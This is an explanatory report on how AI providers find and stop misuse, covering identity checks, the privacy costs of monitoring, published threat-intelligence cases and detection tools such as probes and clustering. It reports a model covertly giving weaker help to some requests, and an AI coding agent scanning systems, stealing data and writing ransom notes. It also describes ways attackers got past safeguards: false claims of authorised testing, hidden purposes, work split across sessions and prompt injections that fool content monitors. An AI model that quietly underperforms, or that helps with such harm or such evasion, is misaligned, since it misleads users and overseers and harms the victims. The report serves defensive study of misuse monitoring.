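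Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and does not assert that any of them meant harm. Several had a credible institution or state funding behind them. An identity check would have confirmed who they were, but the provider would still have had to decide whether to trust their employers and governments. Trusted access therefore replaces a judgement about a person's intentions with one about their affiliations. That judgement is easier to make, but it could wrongly exclude a civilian scientist at a military institute or admit a malicious employee of a famous university.

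The checks suit established organisations best. An independent security researcher can get the lowest tier of access at either company but cannot apply for higher tiers. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work before Anthropic will consider it for offensive access. A new firm could therefore struggle to get the tools it needs to win its first clients. An amateur biologist with no institution cannot join OpenAI's biology scheme.

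Verification would also take some anonymity from people who work under pseudonyms. Some respected security researchers publish under a handle, often because criminals or governments want to identify them. They could show a passport to a provider and stay anonymous to everyone else, but they would have to trust the provider to keep their identity secret. Anthropic leaves ID images with its contractor, Persona, and promises to use them only for verification and to meet its legal and safety obligations, but says it may have to hand them over in response to valid legal demands.

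Applicants who fail OpenAI's verification may never learn why, because support staff cannot give details of the checks. Staff also cannot override a failed verification, and the scheme is unavailable in some regions. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

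This gives a few companies considerable power over who may do research. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cyber access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms allow suspension without a refund. Both companies have safety reasons to act quickly, but they also have commercial interests.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a technical document that its new models would detect requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether (Willison (2026) links to the original Wired scoop). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model. It defended the restriction by citing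 national security and its terms, which forbid customers to build competing systems with its models. An outside researcher would find it hard to tell which reason lay behind a given refusal.

Governments also influence who gets access. The US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models within about a week of their release in June, and Techzine suggested that the company's new ID checks might be a way to resume selling them. Only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A Kenyan hospital or a Brazilian virology institute might pass every check on its honesty and still have to wait for access.

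These objections don't make open access the better choice. Without trusted access, the provider still decides what everybody may do, and it mostly refuses requests about advanced biology. A scheme that admits only large institutions is fairer than a block on everyone, as long as the provider doesn't lose interest in serving everyone else.

Trusted access also can't address a large class of misuse. It works when the dangerous part of a task is a special capability that few people need, such as writing exploits or redesigning a virus. Someone who advertises holiday flats that don't exist or runs fifty fake social media accounts needs only fluent writing, which nearly every customer wants. A provider would have to verify all its users to screen for these people, and most of them could pass with a genuine passport.

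### The case for monitoring less

Providers must therefore rely on monitoring to catch fraud and propaganda, and the second view holds that they do too much of it. Almost every chatbot user is innocent, yet classifiers scan their conversations to find the few who are not. In European human rights law, a state that interferes with privacy must show that the measure serves a legitimate aim, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Private companies are not bound in quite the same way, but it is reasonable to ask them to show the same things.

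The intrusion is serious because people ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and failing marriages, and try out opinions they may drop a minute later. The legal scholar Neil Richards argued in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need to read and think unobserved if they are to explore unpopular ideas. Someone who knows that a machine is checking for signs of extremism may decide not to ask what extremists believe. Nobody would notice the unasked questions, and the people most likely to hold back are those with a good reason to ask, such as a worried parent.

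OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared conversations with an AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and argued that they need the same level of protection. Doctors may break confidence when they suspect that a patient is about to kill someone, but they do not screen every consultation for such patients.

Records kept for one purpose also tend to be used for others. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six American AI companies and found that all six appeared to use people's chats for training by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has urged chatbot companies to resist bulk demands from the authorities for users' conversations. It is concerned more with police access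 than with providers' own searches for abuse, but the authorities can only demand what a provider has kept, and abuse monitoring is one reason providers keep conversations. Providers also pass some conversations to the police on their own initiative.

Verification makes the privacy problem worse in one respect, because it ties sensitive conversations to a passport and a face. Illinois, for one, legally protects biometric data of the kind Anthropic may collect. Verification schemes also tend to require data retention from users who have shown that they are trustworthy. Providers could instead restrict access to dangerous capabilities and then monitor ordinary users much less, since those users could do less harm. Neither company has offered this so far.

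### What the providers reply

Their first answer is that software reads the conversations. In the same 2025 statement, Altman wrote that automated systems would look for serious misuse and that people might review only the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. On this account, most users would never have a conversation read by a person. Critics can reply that a classifier's output has consequences whether or not anyone reads the conversation, and that the chilling effect depends on what users believe about the system.

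Providers also use summaries in place of conversations. Anthropic's Clio system has a model summarise chats, leaving out private details, then groups similar ones and shows staff only groups above a minimum size. This suits research into how people use the model but is less useful for investigations, because investigators eventually have to connect the activity to an account.

A third answer is to let someone other than the AI company hold the data. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, business customers keep the records in cloud storage that they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and describes this arrangement as equivalent to zero data retention. In a similar arrangement, OpenAI requires zero-retention customers who want its strongest cyber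 model to set up a system it calls Private Safety Processing.

This arrangement ought to satisfy a bank worried about its clients' secrets. It works less well if the customer is the suspect, because a front company would be reviewing its own conduct and the provider would have to rely on its automated systems. The arrangement is also designed for businesses, and a person who asks a chatbot about a lump in their breast has no cloud storage for the record and no compliance department to review it.

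### The telephone records precedent

All these measures reduce the intrusion, but proportionality also depends on the benefit. One official inquiry, with access to classified files, has examined the benefit of a comparable programme. From 2006, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the records of a large share of American telephone calls. The records held the numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. If analysts had a reasonable suspicion that a number belonged to a terrorist, they could look up its contacts, those people's contacts, and then one step further. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would bring in more than 420,000 numbers.

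The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* in January 2014. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown plot. In seven years, the programme had "arguably contributed to the identification of an unknown terrorism suspect" in one case.

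That suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) might well have found him anyway. The FBI had already investigated him in 2003 and closed the case.

The board found that investigators had sometimes used the records to rule out an American link to a foreign plot, and had gained extra leads from them on the contacts of known suspects. But it judged that these leads largely duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means. Three of the five members recommended ending the programme. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of the two who disagreed, thought the majority had put too much weight on whether the programme had stopped a particular attack. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

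The finding doesn't apply directly to AI companies. The NSA's searches started from a phone number already under suspicion, so they led to people connected with known suspects. A classifier can work without such a starting point and flag someone with no links to known suspects. Chats also contain much more information than call records. A call record shows that two people spoke and for how long, while a conversation with a model may include the user's plan. And the FBI could get many of the same phone records with an ordinary legal order, while normally only the provider has the chats.

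Those differences suggest that monitoring AI conversations should find more unknown actors than the phone programme did. Most of them also make it more intrusive, because searching content for a plot exposes everything else in it. Other differences favour the providers. The state collected phone records in secret from people who had no say, while an AI company publishes its policy and its users can, at least in principle, go elsewhere. An AI company's model also does part of the work, whereas a telephone company only carries calls, so if the model is writing someone's malware, the company has a better claim to read the conversation than a bystander would.

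The board's method is easier to apply to AI companies than its result. The board asked what investigators would have missed without the records, and set aside the total number of searches and the cases in which the records had merely been useful. An AI company could similarly count the previously unknown actors it first noticed by scanning ordinary accounts and would not have found in time through a tip, a victim's complaint or a search limited to suspicious accounts. The published case studies can supply part of that count.

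## How the actors in published reports were found, and how late

Readers can judge whether a provider stopped an unknown actor in time only if they know what first made an investigator look at the account, whether anyone was already tracking the actor, and how far the campaign had got when the provider closed the account. Companies are usually fairly open about how far a campaign had got, but much vaguer about what started the investigation.

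### Reports that began with a list of names

The earliest public cases can't show how well providers find unknown actors, because the investigators started from actors they already knew. In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) credits "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft". At the time Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them working for states, according to its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft collected data on activity from infrastructure these groups were known to use and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own service.

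None of the five groups was new. Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, had been operating for more than a decade, and Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian one, since at least 2017. Their use of the models was still tentative. Salmon Typhoon asked about intelligence agencies and prominent people, much as one would use a search engine, and a Russian military intelligence group asked about satellite protocols and radar imaging. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models. The two companies therefore caught the groups early in their use of AI, but after their campaigns were under way. The North Korean group, for example, had spent 2023 posing as universities and charities to get information from experts on North Korea.

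Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) applied the same approach to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google's analysts track government-backed hackers by technical signals and match those signals with activity on Google's services. They then examined what the hackers had asked Gemini. They found groups from more than 20 countries, including over ten backed by Iran. One of the Iranian groups, APT42, accounted for more than 30 per cent of Gemini use by Iranian state hackers.

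Google concluded that AI was helping these actors work faster, but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. That conclusion may not hold for other actors, because the sample could not include groups Google had never heard of or known groups whose access to Gemini matched none of Google's signals. For example, Google saw little use by Russian state hackers, who may have preferred other models or been better at hiding.

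OpenAI's later reports also include actors that were already known. In October 2025 OpenAI described the return of a probably Russian influence operation, which was now using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. In February 2026 it banned accounts linked to Rybar, an established Russian media network. In August 2026 it banned a pro-Russian operation that had been promoting an Israel-based think tank with research misattributed to real academics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Any of those academics could have discovered the misattribution by searching for their own name.

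### The cases side by side

Anthropic's reports allow a better test, because nobody seems to have been tracking the actors in several of their cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large extortion campaign, and the company's September 2026 report gives a lead for each of nine influence operations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds two cases in which the first discovery did not come from an AI company's usage records. The table shows the furthest stage that any part of each campaign had reached, and "nobody named" means the company mentions no one who was already tracking the actor.

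| Case | First lead | Who already knew the actor | Stage when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-backed groups, 2024 | Microsoft's tracking | Microsoft | Tentative use of the model, campaigns running elsewhere |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Not stated | Nobody named | Spread |
| North Korean remote workers, 2025 | Public reporting | Journalists and security firms | Spread |
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's own detection | Nobody named | Spread |
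| Russian espionage (GTG-20006), 2026 | Not stated | Security firms | Spread |
| Central African radio, 2026 | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | The same investigators | Spread |
| Kenyan political posts, 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | OpenAI | First use |
| French agency's news sites, 2026 | "Ongoing investigations" | Nobody named | Spread |
| Malaysian election platform, 2026 | "Internal detections" | Nobody named | Spread |
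| Russian state media desks, 2026 | "Internal detections" | Outlets well known | Spread |
| Iranian propaganda offices, 2026 | "Internal investigations" | Institutions well known | Spread |
| Bangladeshi fake news, 2026 | "Internal investigations" | Nobody named | Spread |
| Iranian exile opposition, 2026 | "Internal investigations" | Organisation well known | Spread |
| Emirati influence operation, 2026 | "Internal investigations" | Nobody named | Spread |
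| S2T surveillance pilot, 2026 | Not stated | Journalists, since 2023 | Testing |
| Yemeni rocket cell, 2026 | "Internal investigations" | Nobody named | Testing |
| Malian interception platform, 2026 | Not stated | Nobody named | In service |
| Planned mass break-in, 2026 | Google's study of the attack code | Google | Before first use |
| PromptSpy phone malware, 2026 | The security firm ESET | Nobody named | Working malware, reach unclear |

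Percentages from these rows would mean little, because the companies chose most of the cases and Anthropic supplied the bulk of them. A single well-documented case can still prove that something is possible, such as finding a newcomer without a tip. The stages are the most reliable entries, because victims, websites and broadcasts exist outside the provider's records. "Nobody named" is the least reliable, because an intelligence service could have had a file on the Malaysian platform's makers for years without telling anyone.

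### Hackers: caught after the break-ins

The extortion campaign of summer 2025 shows how much a fairly blatant user could do before being banned. In about a month, one criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, against at least 17 organisations, including health providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic reports that Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped copy out data, including bank details, patient records, Social Security numbers and documents covered by American arms-export rules. Claude then studied the victims' finances to set ransoms, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

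The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that claimed the work was authorised security testing. That might explain the scanning, but not the ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity only in response to the case, which casts doubt on the sceptics' assumption that providers catch users like this one easily. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the account. Some victims had probably seen the ransom notes by the time it noticed the account, so the first hint could have come from outside the company.

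A late ban still has value. If the criminal reached new victims at a steady rate, there was one about every two days, so closing the account a week earlier or later would have changed the number of victim organisations by about four.

The case of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, is probably the best published evidence that a provider can find a new and capable group of hackers by itself. Anthropic says it detected the operation and then investigated its scope and nature. That order suggests that the lead came from the company's own monitoring, since a tip would probably have named a suspect or a victim. But the group had already broken into some of its targets by the time Anthropic detected it.

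The hacking cases of September 2026 follow the same pattern. Anthropic describes five groups or individuals who used Claude to break into other people's systems, and all five had victims before Anthropic banned them. The Russian espionage group, besides stealing mail, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha took student data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. This group looks like a real newcomer, but Anthropic does not say what first led it to this group or to any of the other four.

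Actors were found late partly because attacks can move quickly. In one attack, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A team that reviewed flagged accounts once a day would usually be too late to stop an attack that fast.

In two Iranian cases from the same report, Anthropic appears to have caught the actor earlier. One actor used public photographs, ship transponder data and similar sources to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, and Anthropic mentions no attack that followed. The other built spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Anthropic writes that this actor used Claude to develop and test the tools, not to run live operations, but the actor could have used the finished tools without Claude.

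### Nine influence operations

Anthropic says it explains how it found the activity in each of its nine influence cases, which makes them the most useful published sample of leads. Two began with outside tips, the Central African radio operation and a Kenyan campaign that OpenAI had told Anthropic about. Anthropic credits its own work for finding the other seven, citing "internal investigations" for four, "internal detections" for two and "ongoing investigations" in a region for one.

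If Anthropic's descriptions are taken at face value, it found seven of the nine operations itself. The Kenyan case shows why that figure may be too high. Anthropic writes that it "conducted an internal investigation" based on OpenAI's tip. Without the mention of the tip, this case would look just like the four that Anthropic attributes to internal investigations, so those may also have started with outside tips. The term "internal detections" is more specific, because it suggests that a monitoring system flagged the activity. Anthropic's own systems therefore uncovered between two and seven of the operations.

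The Malaysian platform, one of the two cases with "internal detections", comes closest to what the providers hope for. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold election manipulation. The company used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records and target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

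The news site's domain dated from 10 May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August, so the site was less than four months old when Anthropic acted. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network's own accounts. The company's dashboards showed millions of views and likes, but nobody has verified those figures. Claude had refused several requests, including one that it identified as political defamation. Monitoring for such refusals would be sensible, although Anthropic doesn't reveal whether one of them led to the network's detection.

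In the other case with "internal detections", the detection came much later in the campaign. Four people were using Claude to write and edit material for Russian state media. Anthropic reports that one of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

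#### The radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo is an FM station in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company, had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to write the station's daily scripts and posts, instructing it to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove signs that a machine had written them. Anthropic traced this person to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

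Besides writing news, Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, helped to score the staff's articles and recommended whom to fire. The operator forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry and tracked opposition politicians. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead.

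Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner. The investigators' reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. By then the material was airing daily on national radio. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four for reach, the highest rating it gave any of the nine.

This case supports the sceptics more than any of the others. Anthropic learned of the operation with the widest rated reach from outsiders who had already gathered information on it. Most of its articles looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist, so a classifier that checked them one by one would have had little evidence of misuse. The forged documents and the request to accuse people of being militants were more alarming, but apparently neither had led Anthropic to the account before the tip.

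#### The French agency's news sites

Nobody seems to have been tracking LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind the network of about 70 fake news sites. The agency apparently sold influence to clients with different politics. It had Claude rewrite the same real news story with opposite slants for different audiences, and it published in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

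According to Anthropic, the agency registered the sites' domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic dates the first signs of coordination to that day. These signs were on public websites, where a journalist could have seen them. The ban came in December at the earliest, at least eleven weeks later.

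Anthropic found the account through continuing investigations "in the region". It doesn't name the region, but central Africa seems likely, since Congo's government benefited most from the network's coverage of the conflict. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles, less than 4 per cent, dealt with Congo. A search focused on one region can therefore expose a new actor that works mostly elsewhere, if some of its work touches that region.

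The harm the ban prevented is harder to estimate. Most of the articles drew little observable engagement, which Anthropic attributes to early disruption. But Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to find a real audience. This one had already produced thousands of articles over several months, so it might have remained ignored even without the ban.

#### Published, but not always read

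Anthropic says it often stops operations before they get off the ground, but none of the nine cases is a clear example. In every case at least some of the material was already in circulation, though in Kenya it stayed within a small group of accounts on one platform. Anthropic may have banned other operations earlier without reporting them.

An operation with a small audience can still do serious harm. The operation linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK got a low rating for reach, Category Two. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations in that person's name with contacts, some of them inside Iran. They also used 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. One such conversation could endanger someone living under a government that arrests its opponents, even if nobody else ever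 saw it.

Anthropic is not always consistent about how far an operation got. The Emirati operation wrote testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its overview of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The operation had spread on social media, but its most serious effect remains uncertain.

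The nine cases count against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, that providers find only actors someone else has already identified. The French agency, the Turkish company and the Bangladeshi operator all appear to have been previously unknown, and Anthropic credits its own work with finding them. The cases count against that argument even if some of those investigations began with a hint from outside.

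### Weapons and surveillance software

Providers have more time to find users working on weapons or surveillance projects than users who are hacking. The published cases reflect this, though in two of them a ban could not undo everything.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code for steering and stabilising the weapons, another did research, and a third checked the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions.

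The failed rocket test came before the ban, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The group was caught early in terms of visible harm, because its campaign had reached testing but not a real target. The catch was less early in terms of engineering, because the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude and could continue some of its work after the ban.

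Anthropic found the Yemeni group through "internal investigations into suspected weapons development", a phrase it uses for four of its six weapons cases. It doesn't say what raised the suspicion. The clearest description of an internal trigger in the September 2026 report is in a biology case, where a classifier blocked a grant application and the application's link to a military research institute prompted a wider inquiry. A similar description of the Yemeni case would have made it much stronger evidence that providers can find unknown actors themselves. Governments had also been studying missile programmes in Yemen for years, so they may already have known about the group.

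In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic connects the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user gave Claude posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each writer's location, political leanings and demographic group. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake online personas, which Anthropic thinks were not yet in use. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

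This is the earliest clear catch in the surveillance cases, but the company, S2T, was already known. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic says its findings independently corroborate that investigation, which suggests that Anthropic noticed the activity before it recognised the company. The brochure implies that S2T was selling similar tools before it used Claude, so the ban probably delayed a new version of the product and left the older business intact.

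The ban came too late to stop an interception platform in Mali. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic reports that it covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and can produce an intelligence file on any phone number. The subscriber had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that produces those files.

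Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work but didn't affect the finished platform, because it uses local models. In a case like this, the provider needs to act before delivery, because it can't see or interrupt the project once the software runs elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say how long the consultant had been working before it noticed.

### Campaigns that outsiders found first

If the providers' argument is right, outsiders should rarely discover a campaign before the company whose model it uses. The radio station in Bangui is one exception. Another came in 2025, when Anthropic found a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean remote workers, who use false identities to get programming jobs at foreign technology companies. The first leads came from public reporting, and private exchanges of intelligence led to more accounts.

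Their use of Claude helps to explain why. According to Anthropic, 61 per cent of the activity was front-end development, or building the parts of websites and apps that users see. Another 26 per cent was other programming and scripting. Nearly nine-tenths of the activity was therefore work that legitimate programmers also do. The workers hid who they were and that their salaries were meant to fund North Korea's weapons programmes, which an employer or a journalist could discover more easily than a classifier could detect from code.

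Google had a similar experience with PromptSpy, malware that gives an attacker control of an Android phone. It sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to Gemini, which replies with instructions on where to tap or swipe. Although all these requests went to Google's own model, Google credits the security firm ESET with identifying the malware first. Google then analysed it, found further abilities and disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets.

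Google's records may have contained a clue all along, since the malware sent a fixed set of instructions with its requests. But those instructions gave Gemini a harmless role and asked it to work out positions on a screen, which many legitimate apps also need. If only a few phones were infected, there may also have been too little traffic to stand out. ESET could see the purpose of the requests because it examined the malware itself.

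It is unclear whether Microsoft or Anthropic found the Russian espionage group first. The group had taken over guest Wi-Fi at hotels to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine, and Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026. Anthropic published its account in September but gives no date for its ban. It is also unclear whether Volexity or OpenAI first found the hackers that both reported in October 2025. Publication dates don't settle either case, because a company may publish months after it acts.

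Google made the most promising early catch of 2026 without relying on what people asked a chatbot. In May it reported that several prominent cybercriminals had been planning to break into many systems at once. They had a working attack on a popular tool for administering computers, using a flaw that the tool's developers did not know about. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the developers and believes it may have stopped the criminals before they could use the attack.

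Google inferred that an AI model had helped because the attack code contained tutorial-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, and it mentions no warning from another AI company. If they used a commercial model, its provider could have seen the attack being developed. They may equally have run a model on their own machines, where no provider could have seen anything.

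## Can software find a campaign nobody has described?

When Anthropic credits "internal detections" with a find, it could mean several kinds of software. Some programs recognise only misuse that somebody has already described. Others can find a campaign without a description by grouping similar conversations, picking out departures from normal use or linking accounts that behave alike. But the campaign still has to be big, odd or coordinated enough to stand out from other chatbot use.

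### Classifiers and probes

To build a classifier, a provider gathers examples of a kind of misuse along with innocent examples, and trains a program to tell them apart. The program scores each new message and flags those that score above a threshold the provider sets. This can expose actors nobody has heard of. A new ransomware gang, for example, still needs ransomware, and its requests probably resemble those of older gangs.

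Most classifiers read the conversation as text. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each word. The model computes these anyway, so a probe needs little extra computation and can check every word as it arrives.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects hacking from the activations of a model called Beam. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, and a language model labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about what users may do. After training on more than a million labelled chunks, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks in a test set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of the same chunks, caught 72.7 per cent. Both had thresholds meant to flag at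 most 5 per cent of innocent conversations.

The probe did less well on requests from other sources. On a public set of isolated hacking requests, its recall fell to 78.7 per cent, and it flagged 5.7 per cent of the innocent security questions that Alfano and colleagues tested alongside them. The hacking requests covered techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that the researchers had also used to plan their training data. Recall might fall further on kinds of misuse that the catalogue omits.

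*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows how badly a monitor can fail on something its description doesn't cover. The study tested 17 monitor set-ups, some of them on prompt injections, in which an email or web page contains instructions that hijack an AI agent. On injections, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged what the agent did scored 0.99. The off-the-shelf safety classifiers among the monitors had no category for injections.

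A broad description ("the agent is doing something harmful") therefore carried over better than a description of harmful content. But someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and Pramod and colleagues call the full set of harmful intents "unknowable in advance". They conclude that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because real adversaries can be more inventive than the people who write benchmarks.

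### Clio and its successors

Clustering doesn't need a list of harms. Anthropic built its Clio system partly to find "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody at the company had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as the task the user wanted done. Clio also records simple facts like the number of turns.
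2. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
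4. A model reads samples from each group and gives it a title and a summary.
5. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that staff can browse on a map. They can colour the map by, for example, how fast each group is growing.

This is cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 chats they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is a good result for ordinary topics, but the chats included no hidden campaigns, so the test didn't measure what share of them Clio would find.

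The best evidence that Clio can find an undescribed campaign is its discovery of a spam network. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and banned them. Clio also found a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to start sexual role-play, and some that were reselling access to Claude.

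For investigations like these, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. People may also choose which conversations Clio analyses. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about American politics and voting, and ran Clio only on those. Most of the election activity Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, which its rules forbid.

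Clio has also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. A model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and staff compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with CVs, programmers asking about networking and security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. The classifiers also missed content such as translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats the model's score as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

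Clio's main weakness is detecting rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". This is partly because k-means puts every conversation into some group. Suppose a provider sorts a million conversations into 5,000 groups, averaging 200 each. A weapons project that appears in eight conversations is unlikely to get its own group. Those conversations will probably be grouped with those of aerospace students, under a title that describes the students.

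One line of later research concentrates on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is an attack that extracts private information from summaries like Clio's. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal protections with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be almost the same if any one record were missing. *SHIP* (2026) continues this work and compares five methods that offer such guarantees. Systems with this guarantee suit public research, but they are a poor fit for investigators looking for a single dangerous user, because the guarantee is designed to hide any single record.

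*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) is closer to what investigators need. It looks for new kinds of illicit promotion by having a language model label each text, then grouping the labels by meaning. The model produced 197 different labels when it started from existing categories and 2,909 when it could label freely. Many of these were presumably different words for the same thing, so the grouping step is needed, and analysts still have to check the results.

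Clio analyses conversations in batches, so a fast campaign could be over before anyone looks at the results. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clusters requests as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then compares the request's embedding with the centres of existing clusters, and adds the request to a nearby cluster or starts a new one. When a cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests, possibly from different accounts, a second model reads them together.

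The researchers tested this on hacking campaigns that they had spread over several accounts and hidden in simulated traffic, with 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one. The system caught 65.8 per cent of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 per cent of innocent conversations. At the same false positive rate, a monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 per cent. With only ten innocent conversations per harmful one, the system caught between 81 and 87 per cent, at a somewhat higher false positive rate. Real services have a far larger share of innocent traffic than either test. The method also still relies on a description, because the suspicion scores come from a monitor with a written policy on hacking.

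### Summaries of summaries

Clio compares many users, but an investigator may need to understand just one, whose history can be too long for a model to read at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic deals with this. In the paper's example, a user has Claude click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. An investigator can't tell which from one click, but might be able to from a record of thousands.

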